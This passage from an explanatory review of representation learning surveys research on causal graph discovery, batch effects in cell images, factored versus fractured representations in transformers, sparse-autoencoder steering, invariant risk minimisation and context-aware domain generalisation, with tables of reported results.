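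The system's training pictures come with labels that give the variables' values, such as how far each domino tilts, so it does not have to discover the variables. It still has to learn the causal graph and an accurate scale. If the encoder reads a tilt of 20 degrees as 17, the system cannot reliably predict what will happen when someone sets the tilt to 20. It therefore first sets each variable to known values in a fixed rotation and learns a correction from the pictures. It then chooses interventions, giving priority to the variable with the most arrows whose direction is still unknown.

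In a controlled test with the dominoes, 1,800 extra records from interventions were enough to recover the true graph. The same number of extra observational records left six edges without a direction. This agrees with the theory, since different causal graphs can produce the same observational data. Actively choosing the intervention targets was no more efficient than continuing the fixed rotation, so the benefit came from the interventions themselves.

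The test of the scale correction suggests that a representation should not be judged only by how well it predicts the factors. Ding and colleagues compared their method with one that retrained the part of the network that reads the variables. The retrained version read the variables more accurately, with an average error of 11.4 against 12.9 (in thousandths), but its error in predicting the effects of interventions was about twice as large, at 10.0 against 5.0. The retraining also changed the decoder, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference. Compared with no correction, the scale correction reduced the average error in predicted effects in only two of three training runs.

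The full system found the exact graph in two of eight simulated tasks and made the fewest errors of the three methods in six of the tasks. It made nine errors on a task with a spring. The training code, raw data and trained models are private, so these results are hard to check independently.

### Cell images and batch effects

Biological data don't include a record of the true inputs that a method's results could be checked against. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Biomedical Observations* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for recovering causal factors from several kinds of measurement, such as a patient's scan and blood test. The paper reports good results on artificial and real data, but the method assumes that users know how many factors lie behind each kind of measurement, which the paper calls potentially unrealistic. It leaves a detailed comparison on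 standard biomedical benchmarks to future work.

Researchers can also test whether separating the factors helps with a practical task. Nelson and colleagues did this for *batch effects*, differences between groups of samples that come from the equipment or procedure rather than the biology. The weaker lamp in laboratory B causes one. Batch effects can occur even within one laboratory, for instance between the plates that hold the cells, and biologists can almost never measure all their sources.

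The researchers took pictures of stained cells from RxRx3-core, a large library in which some cells had a gene disrupted by CRISPR. They passed the pictures through OpenPhenom, a *masked autoencoder*, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Without changing the network, they applied whitening and linear ICA to its representation, as they had with rendered images.

For each gene, they then trained classifiers on 80% of the plates to tell disrupted cells from untreated ones, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Testing on separate plates matters because some plates held only untreated cells. A classifier could do well in training by recognising those plates, but that would not help on plates it had never seen.

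The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen disrupted sample above a randomly chosen untreated one. A classifier that guesses at random would get 0.5 on average.

| Gene | Original representation | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
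| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.706 |

ICA gave the best result for all six genes, but whitening alone accounted for more than half of the improvement in every case. For CYP11B1, whitening added 0.029 and ICA a further 0.017. For PLK1, whose disruption was already the easiest to detect, the two steps together added only 0.012.

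The random rotation is the most useful comparison because it contains the same information as the ICA rotation. The difference between them, 0.023 to 0.043, must therefore come from the choice of coordinates. This choice matters because the classifiers combine many decision trees, and a tree tests one coordinate at a time. A threshold on a mixed coordinate such as *d* + *l* fails when the lighting changes, as the rule from laboratory A did in laboratory B. A tree can approximate *d* by combining many tests on mixed coordinates, but this requires more data.

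The random rotation did worse than plain whitening for five of the six genes. The whitened coordinates were therefore already better than arbitrary ones, and ICA improved on them.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how concentrated the useful information was by comparing classifiers that used the most important quarter of the coordinates with classifiers that used the rest. With the original representation, the first group scored 16% higher than the second. The advantage rose to 29% after a random rotation, 33% after whitening and 39% after ICA.

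These results are good evidence that ICA makes the biological signal easier to use on unseen plates. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the method disentangles biological variation from batch effects. But both the classification and concentration scores measure how well coordinates predict the disrupted gene, and a coordinate can predict the gene well even if it also changes with the lamp.

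The test of generalisation also has limits. The researchers tested the classifiers on plates that were not used to train them, but estimated the whitening and ICA transformations from pictures across the whole library, including unlabelled pictures from the test plates. Every plate came from the same library, so the experiment does not show whether the same coordinates would work on pictures from an outside laboratory.

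A more direct test of separation would be to try to predict the plate from the coordinates that best reveal a disrupted gene, using only untreated cells. Treated cells appear on only some of the plates, so if they were included, even a purely biological coordinate would help predict the plate.

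## What is found inside networks trained only to predict

Training rewarded OpenPhenom only for reconstructing hidden parts of images, not for separating a gene's effect from a plate's. Yet rotating its coordinates made the biological signal easier to use. Language models train in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers who have looked inside such networks disagree about whether this training separates factors by itself.

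### Transformers and their activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are *transformers*, which turn each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and pass these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an *MLP* then processes each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The model uses the final list to give every possible next token a probability. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called *activations*.

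A transformer can represent a factor with a direction, or a *subspace* of several directions, instead of a single number. If the subspaces for different factors are perpendicular (orthogonal), a change within one doesn't affect the position in the others. A rotation would then give each factor its own group of coordinates, so the representation is disentangled apart from that rotation.

### Two hidden processes in four letters

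Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, argue that training a network only to predict leads it to separate explanatory factors. Their smallest example uses a process with two hidden states. In state 1, it always emits 1, and half the time it then moves to state 2. In state 2, half the time it emits 0 and returns to state 1, and otherwise it emits 1 and stays. (The probabilities of one half are chosen for simplicity.) Two copies of this process run side by side, and an observer sees only one letter for each pair of symbols: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11.

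To predict the next letter as well as possible, the observer must track how probable each hidden state is. There are four combinations of states, and their probabilities add up to 1, so a *joint* representation needs three numbers. A *factored* representation needs only two, one for the probability that each process is in state 1.

Suppose all four combinations are equally likely at first and the observer sees B. The first process has emitted 0, so it must now be in state 1. The second has emitted 1, so it is in state 1 with probability 1/3. The probability that both are in state 1 is 1 × 1/3, and the probabilities of the other three combinations are calculated the same way. These two probabilities therefore determine the whole joint representation.

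This works because the factors are *conditionally independent*, so an observer who has seen the letter can update their belief about each process separately. The processes may still influence each other. For example, the second process's rules could depend on the symbol the first has just emitted, because the letter reveals that symbol to the observer.

The factored representation stops working if a faulty transmitter replaces half the letters with random ones. Suppose the first letter is A. A genuine letter is A with probability 1/16 and a random letter is A with probability 1/4, so this A is genuine with probability 0.2. If it is genuine, both processes are in state 1. If it is random, the observer has learned nothing. Each process is therefore in state 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability that both are in state 1 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Multiplying the separate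 probabilities gives 0.36 instead, because the factored representation leaves out the correlation between the two processes. This makes its predictions less accurate.

### Five processes in 433 tokens

The main experiment combined five hidden processes. Three emitted one of three symbols at each step and two emitted one of four, which made 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. Shai and colleagues gave each combination its own token and added a start-of-sequence token, for a total of 433. Nothing in the data indicated, for example, that tokens 18 and 19 shared four of their five hidden symbols.

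The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so a factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Each additional process of this kind adds two dimensions to the factored representation and roughly triples the number in the joint one.

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. During training, that number fell and levelled off at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135. The residual stream of the transformer in this test had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held the full joint representation, but transformers with 480 gave similar results.

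Shai and colleagues could also read the belief about each process from the activations with a linear regression. This alone doesn't show that the factors were separate, because a joint representation contains the same beliefs. To test for separation, they varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations changed. After training, the dimensions of the five processes' subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they barely overlapped. The separation began in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

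The network also separated the factors when each process depended on the symbols of the ones before it, as the theory predicts. The noisy version is more informative because separating the factors reduces accuracy there. With 20% of the tokens randomised, the activations stayed close to the number of dimensions needed for a factored representation throughout training. With more noise, they shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and expanded later, as the network learned the correlations.

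Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of an inductive bias towards factoring. Another possible explanation is that the network learns the separate beliefs first because they account for most of the achievable improvement. Either way, the network passes through a factored stage without being trained to. Older recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, behaved similarly when small, but the pattern was less clear in larger ones.

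These results don't conflict with the 2019 impossibility theorem, which concerns separate draws from a single distribution. Here the network saw sequences, and the order of the tokens carried information about the hidden processes. There were also only a few processes, and each followed the same rules in every sequence.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform well even if its internal representation is badly organised. They call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, for instance one way of adding for calculus and another for physics. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change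 the leaves in the background. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which each concept has one mechanism and different concepts don't interfere.

The evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws a single picture. The network takes the position of a pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every position produces the picture. Researchers can draw a picture for any neuron inside the network in the same way, which lets them see what that neuron contributes.

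Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from a set of 15. The software then made altered copies of the networks that drew the parents for the next round. There was no target picture. One line of descent led to a skull, and Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

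The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons produce pictures that are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues selected the published examples to show both networks at their best, but released the complete set.

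A disentangled representation can look messy neuron by neuron if it has been rotated, and the subspaces that Shai and colleagues found would not show up in single neurons either. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and with changes along random directions in the space of weights. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though these tests do not rule out every other change of coordinates.

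The order of learning may explain the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent was used to fit the finished picture from the start. In a 2011 study, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to reproduce given pictures and obtained networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals, so gradient descent itself may not be the cause.

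### What a single picture can show

The skull experiment shows that two networks can have the same outputs but very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary training separates factors. The training data contained one skull with its mouth in one position, so the trained network could not have learned from the data to control mouth opening separately. Bengio's test for factors is whether someone could change them one at a time, and by that test the Picbreeder network is remarkable for having a separate mouth control at all. Picbreeder's visitors may have produced that control by choosing which variations to keep.

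The symmetry is a fairer test, because it was present in the data and the trained network did not use it. But the network was trained on every pixel, so it could reproduce the picture without using the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other pictures, but all three came from Picbreeder, where people had already selected for appealing regularities. They suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually develops a shared mechanism for the symmetry. That would be closer to how a language model is trained, with many examples of most things.

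The evidence from language models is suggestive. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but could not do the same with the words of a sentence. Researchers have also found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular group of squares.

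The failures suggest that a skill was tied to its setting, but they can have other causes. For example, replacing single words can make a sentence ungrammatical, which is not a problem with a list of numbers. The successes are just as ambiguous. As Kumar and colleagues point out, GPT-4 might add everything with one mechanism, or it might have enough separate mechanisms to cover all the usual cases. Testing answers alone therefore cannot settle the question, particularly as models improve.

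### Rewarding regularity during training

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce more orderly networks with gradient descent. Their method adds a small autoencoder, which they call a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), that learns to compress and rebuild the main network's activations. The main network then minimises

task error + λ × the autoencoder's reconstruction error,

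where λ sets the strength of the second term. The activations have to follow patterns simple enough for the small autoencoder to capture. The method rescales them first, so that the main network can't reduce the penalty just by making them smaller.

If the autoencoder learned from all the activations, it might adapt to the irregular ones and so remove the pressure on them. The researchers therefore trained it only on the activations it already reconstructed best.

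The researchers first applied the method to a Picbreeder butterfly. In successful runs, more neurons produced symmetrical pictures than with ordinary training. But the results varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse. The researchers judged the improvement by eye.

In the second test, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which *x*/*y* is the number from 0 to 96 that, when multiplied by *y*, gives *x* after subtracting any multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 = 97 + 1. There are 9,312 such problems, and the transformer trained on half of them. Networks often solve the training problems early and the unseen ones only much later, a delayed success known as *grokking*. In one typical run, the transformer solved the training half in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the rest.

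The table shows the median number of steps, over eight runs, before the transformer solved at least 99% of the unseen problems. All runs used weight decay, which is known to speed up grokking. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps.

| Activations that the autoencoder compresses | UFO method | Autoencoder trained on all activations | Random autoencoder, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
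| One attention link, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention links, for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One MLP neuron, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's MLP neurons, for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

The best version cut the median number of steps about twelvefold, and every version of the method beat its controls. Without weight decay, the same version cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs never succeeded. When the method was applied to single MLP neurons, seven of eight runs failed. The step counts exclude the extra computation each step requires, and Sheppard and colleagues tuned the method's settings by trial and error.

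This is good evidence that pressure towards simple activations can speed up generalisation on a small, highly regular task. It is not direct evidence of separate factors, because an autoencoder can compress activations to mixed factors as easily as to separate ones. Even a random autoencoder cut the number of steps to roughly a half or a third in two of the four versions, so part of the benefit comes from compressing the activations in any way.

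### How similar independently trained models are

If training did not tend to organise networks in a particular way, separate runs should produce unrelated representations. Nelson and colleagues measured how similar the representations were in pairs of models trained independently on the same data with the same objective. The models included Pythia-160M, a small language model, as well as masked autoencoders and ResNet-18, an image classifier.

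They fitted several kinds of transformation from one model's representation to the other's and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

| Pair | Reordering and sign changes | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map | ICA on each model, then reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
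| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The models have much in common. A rotation removes between a third and a half of the error that remains after reordering, and for the masked autoencoders a general linear map removes most of it. The Pythia models agree less closely, even though Roeder and colleagues had proved that perfectly trained language models agree up to a linear map in their last layer before the output. Nelson and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the transformations, which favours the more flexible transformations.

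The ICA column is the most relevant to separating factors. Finding a rotation requires comparing the two models input by input, while ICA runs on each model separately and only the reordering afterwards uses both. ICA still achieved 25% of the rotation's improvement for Pythia and 59% for the first pair of autoencoders, so the models share some preferred directions as well as an overall shape.

This kind of agreement concerns statistical identifiability and does not make a representation correct. Two models can match perfectly under the second test even if one separates the factors and the other holds a rotated mixture of them. Two copies of Shai and colleagues' noisy-channel transformer, stopped early in training, could agree closely while both lacked the correlations needed for the best predictions.

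### Sparse autoencoders and known concepts

Researchers who study a finished language model usually have no list of its factors. A popular tool for finding candidates is the *sparse autoencoder*. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, but a sparse one turns the activations **x** into a longer list **f**, in which most entries should be zero for any given input, and rebuilds **x** from that list. The simplest type minimises

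‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version. The second term makes every active entry costly. The hope is that each entry, called a *feature*, will stand for one concept, even if the model itself spreads its concepts over many overlapping neurons.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on sentences with known concepts. They used grammar rules to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences that varied in four ways: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense and positive, and its domain is science. They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several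 types of sparse autoencoder on the activations. In some versions of the training data, they made positive sentiment and science occur together more often.

The first test was whether the models' activations contained the concepts. Linear classifiers, or probes, trained on labelled sentences recognised each concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on unrelated ones. Anyone with labels could therefore read each concept separately from the activations.

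The sparse autoencoders were trained without labels, and the single feature that best matched each concept generally correlated with it much less strongly than the probes did. Their DCI scores for disentanglement and informativeness were high, so most features responded to only one concept and together they contained all four. But completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features, which helps explain the lower correlations. With most types of autoencoder, a probe needed about ten features before its performance levelled off, and with the simplest type even 50 were not enough.

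Some spreading across features may be unavoidable. In experiments by Shai and colleagues, the belief about one hidden process varied in two dimensions, and a single feature cannot capture both.

### Whether changing one concept disturbs the others

High disentanglement scores suggest that one could change a concept without changing the others. Mueller and colleagues tested this by *steering* the model: they took the best feature for each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest normal level while the model processed a sentence. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the evidence for each concept value had changed.

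Their *selectivity* score divides the size of the intended change by the sum of the sizes of the changes in unrelated concepts. A score of 0.5 means the side effects add up to twice the intended effect. Since each feature can disturb seven to nine unrelated values, the average side effect would be about a quarter as large as the intended one. The table gives the average score over features when science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 in the autoencoder's training data.

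| Type of sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the largest entries) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but in every column the combined side effects were larger on average than the intended effect. A few features did much better, scoring up to 1.29. Raising the correlation did not consistently make the results worse, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause.

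When the researchers also steered two features at once, the result matched the sum of their separate effects almost exactly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. Effects can add up this way and still be mixed, so the match does not prove that the features are independent. In the cell example, darkness is 2*d* − *l*, so the drug and the lamp both change it even though they do not interact.

The choice of feature may be part of the problem, because the feature that best detects a concept in the input is not necessarily the one that controls it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated influence on the output, the effects became larger but slightly less selective. Steering at five times the normal maximum is also an extreme change, and gentler steering might give better selectivity scores. The study covers only four simple concepts in two small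 models, but it shows that a good score for reading concepts does not guarantee the ability to change them one at a time.

### Where the two cases conflict

Shai and colleagues asked whether a network represents its beliefs about different factors in different directions. Kumar and colleagues also asked whether it uses one mechanism wherever the same rule applies. A network could pass the first test and fail the second if, for example, it represented the running total and the type of object in perpendicular subspaces but had one circuit for adding pencils and another for adding chickens.

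Two groups make conflicting predictions about large models trained on ordinary text. Shai and colleagues expect these models to be under extreme pressure to represent factors separately, because a joint representation of so many factors would never fit. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to persist, above all in subjects with little training data. Sheppard and colleagues find support for both views. Language models represent days of the week and colours in simple, regular shapes, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured representations of thinly covered ones.

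An experiment to decide this would have to plant a known rule in a large model's training text. For example, researchers could invent an unusual way of keeping accounts and write documents in which shops, laboratories and farms all use it, with a thousand shop documents for every farm document. Once the model gave correct answers in all three settings, they would find the subspace that carries the running total in shop documents by varying the total and holding everything else fixed. They would then alter the activations in that subspace while the model worked on a farm problem. Representations can change with the prompt, so they would need to repeat the test with many wordings.

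If the model has one mechanism for the rule, the farm answer should change by the right amount and the kind of animal should stay the same. If it has a separate mechanism for farms, the answer should either not change or change erratically, even though the model solved the problem correctly before. Teaching the model a revised rule using only shop documents would also show whether its farm answers change to match. Training several copies with different numbers of farm documents would show whether more data merges the mechanisms or only improves each one.

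## How systems infer and use the context they operate in

A system that moves from one laboratory to another can rely only on features that mean the same thing everywhere, in which case it needs no information about the laboratory. Alternatively, it can infer from its input images which laboratory it is in and adjust its answers, which requires some representation of the environment.

### Ignoring what varies

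Arjovsky and colleagues gave the cautious approach its best-known form in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). A predictor's *risk* is its average error in an environment. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out, a representation Φ yields an invariant predictor if a single classifier w, applied to Φ, has the lowest possible risk in every environment at once:

w ∈ arg min R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every environment e.

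Here w̄ ranges over all the classifiers the method could use. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises the total training risk over the pairs of Φ and w that meet this condition.

In the cell example, a representation based on darkness fails the condition because the best rule for estimating the drug's effect from darkness depends on the lamp. A representation based on the shrinkage of the nucleus meets it, provided the lamp does not warm the cells. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* notes that the exact optimisation problem is generally infeasible because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. The main guarantee, which covers linear models, is that the predictor stays invariant in unseen environments if the training environments are diverse enough.

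Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, illustrate how ignoring a feature that varies between environments can reduce accuracy in familiar ones. They use Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the task is to say whether a digit is below 5. The labels are noisy, so the digit's shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The background colour gives the right answer 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in a third environment that is not used in training. An ordinary model scored 84.6% in the training environments and 10.2% in the third. A model that used only shape scored 72.8% and 73.1%, though the researchers built in this restriction rather than training the model with invariant risk minimization (IRM). Ignoring colour therefore lowered accuracy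 by about 12 percentage points in the training environments and raised it by about 63 in the third.

Other researchers have described the same drawback more generally. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) shows that stable inputs guarantee a minimum level of performance, while adding unstable inputs improves performance within any given environment. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each additional environment shrinks the set of features that are invariant across all of them, so a feature that works in nine hospitals out of ten is lost. According to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, the theory guarantees that an invariant model's risk is bounded, but not that it is low. For example, a model that predicts a disease only from its causes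 may be invariant, but it ignores the patient's symptoms, including any that have the same relationship to the disease in every environment.

A system does better to ignore what varies between environments when a new environment may differ from the old ones in ways it cannot detect or has never learned to handle. If the system can identify the environment and has trained on similar ones, ignoring this variation wastes information.

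### Identifying the laboratory without labels

Suppose a system reduces each picture to one measurement of darkness. The measurements centre on 0 in laboratory A and on 1 in laboratory B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the two laboratories are equally likely, the best guess is A for a measurement below 0.5 and B for one above it. In laboratory A, 31% of measurements exceed 0.5, and in laboratory B the same share fall below it, so the system guesses the wrong laboratory 31% of the time.

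The mean of 25 measurements also centres on 0 or 1, but its standard deviation is 1/√25 = 0.2. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from either centre, and the error rate drops to about 0.6%. The system can then subtract 0 or 1 from each measurement to correct for the laboratory. If it had to treat both laboratories alike and subtracted 0.5 from every measurement, each corrected measurement would be off by 0.5.

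This correction assumes that the lamp causes the difference. If laboratory B's cells are darker because it tests higher doses, subtracting 1 removes a real effect of the drug. The 25 measurements look the same in either case.

*Marginal transfer learning* applies this idea to deep networks. One network summarises a set of unlabelled inputs from the current environment, regardless of their order, and a second network uses the summary together with the input in question to make a prediction. Müller and colleagues proved that the extra inputs can help only under two conditions:

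- They carry information about the environment that the input in question lacks, or I(E; S | X) > 0.
- Knowing the environment changes the prediction for that input, or I(Y; E | X) > 0.

X is the input, S the set of extra inputs, E the environment and Y the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in this case when X is already known. If S identifies the environment exactly, the second condition is also sufficient. This condition rules out *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs differs between environments but the right answer for each input stays the same.

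Users can check both conditions by training a few models for comparison. Müller and colleagues did so on two collections of pictures, each drawn from several sources. In PACS, a single picture was nearly always enough to identify its source, so a set of pictures added nothing. In OfficeHome, a set helped to identify the source, but even the true source label did not improve classification. As the theory predicts, context did not help in either case.

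A system can also use a summary of its environment to detect that the environment is new. In Colored MNIST, the background colour agrees with the digit's shape in 70% and 65% of pictures in the two training environments, but in only 30% in the new one. Detecting this change requires a set of pictures, though they need not be labelled. Müller and colleagues used the ordinary model when the summary resembled those from training and the shape-only model otherwise. This combination scored 84.1% in the familiar environments and 73.1% in the new one, close to the better model in each. When they based the choice on single pictures, accuracy in the new environment was only 14.0%.

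A model can detect a new environment and still predict poorly in it. Müller and colleagues also trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in every season except winter. Its summaries distinguished winter from the other seasons perfectly, but its squared error still rose from 2.09 to 5.7, almost as high as the ordinary model's 6.08. When a model has no reliable fallback, declining to predict may be the most useful response.

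### In-Context Risk Minimization

A summary can lose details that matter for a particular prediction. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, let the model look back at the individual inputs instead. Their method, In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM), trains a transformer as follows:

1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a sequence of labelled examples from it.
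2. Have the transformer predict the label of each example from its input and all the earlier *inputs* in the sequence. It does not see the earlier labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the total error over the sequence, then repeat with another environment.

After training, the weights stay fixed. Pictures from a new environment arrive one at a time, and each becomes context for those that follow. In the cell example, the transformer would grade the first picture from laboratory B with no information about the lamp, and the twenty-sixth with 25 earlier pictures for comparison.

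Gupta and colleagues compare ICRM with *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary practice of pooling all the data and minimising the average error. They proved that an ideal ICRM model with no context makes the same predictions as an ideal ERM model. As the context from a training environment grows, the uncertainty about the label approaches that of a model that receives the environment's identity:

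H(Y | X, C) → H(Y | X, E),

where C is the context and H measures the remaining uncertainty. The proof assumes that a long enough context reveals everything about the environment that matters for the prediction. ICRM then beats ERM whenever I(Y; E | X) > 0, which is the second condition of Müller and colleagues.

The guarantee is weaker for new environments. Gupta and colleagues assume two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions, and describe each environment by the parameters of those distributions. They prove that there is an in-context algorithm that predicts as well as possible if the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its two classes swapped. The theorem does not show that training will find this algorithm.

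They also argue that adapting to an environment can itself be a form of invariance. No fixed threshold on darkness works in both laboratories, but a threshold on darkness *minus the laboratory's average* does, as long as both test similar doses. This rule stays the same across laboratories, even though the average it subtracts changes. A method that takes only one picture at a time as input cannot find the rule because it doesn't have the laboratory's average.

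The table shows average percentage accuracy in environments not used in training. In FEMNIST, each environment is one person's handwriting; in Rotated MNIST, an angle of rotation; in Camelyon17, a hospital that supplied tissue images for detecting tumours; and in Tiny ImageNet-C, a way of corrupting photographs. ICRM-Mix is a version of ICRM whose training sequences mix pictures from all the environments.

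| Data | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 pictures of context | ICRM-Mix, 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

The results on FEMNIST fit the theory well. Without context, ICRM does about as well as ERM, and adding 100 characters by the same writer as context improves it by 9 points. Most of that gain appears with 25 characters, and the gain largely disappears when the training sequences mix writers.

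The largest gain, on Camelyon17, must have another source. ICRM beats ERM by 23 points there before it has seen any other picture from the new hospital, and adding context then lowers its accuracy slightly. Mixing the hospitals during training makes almost no difference. The same architecture trained without context scored only 50.1%, so the transformer alone does not explain the gain either. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning to compare pictures during training produces better image features. That would be useful, but it would not mean that the model had identified the hospital.

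A model that adapts to its context could pick up a harmful correlation that happens to predict well in one environment.

Later methods have continued in both directions. Yan and Guo (2025), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, returned to a simple summary, the average features of a small batch, and reported the best results to date on standard benchmarks. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests models that predict how a simulated world will change after an action. Training covered several movement rules one at a time, and the test combined them in pairs. With weights frozen, accuracy on new pairs rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with the longest context. The model did worse on a kind of rule not seen in training, a gate that blocks sideways movement. Context improved overall accuracy, but the model often predicted movement through the gate.

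### Agents that receive the context as an input

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Contextual* reinforcement learning covers related tasks whose rules depend on a context, such as the strength of gravity or the weight of a robot's load. Designers can give the agent this context directly, so that its *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) depends on both the context and the current state.

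Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) show in *Contextualize Me* why an agent may need information about its context. If the agent can reach the same state in two contexts and the best action there differs, no policy that depends on the state alone can be optimal in both. Biedenkapp (2026) gives a small example in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward only if they differ, so an agent with no information about the context can only guess.

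Benjamins and colleagues compared a general agent with specialists in a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart. They trained the general agent on 64 pole lengths without giving it the length, and trained one specialist for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed about 40% fewer attempts.

Giving an agent the context as an extra input helped in some tasks but not others. A simulated walker in fluids of varying thickness learned faster and performed better when it received the thickness. With a swinging pendulum of varying length, the extra input did not clearly change average performance, and the agent without it did far better on some test lengths. An agent still has to learn how the extra number should affect its actions, and a limited range of training contexts may not teach it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning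 from Few Training Contexts* (2025) addresses this limit by estimating how the rules change near a training context and using the estimates to create training data for neighbouring contexts.

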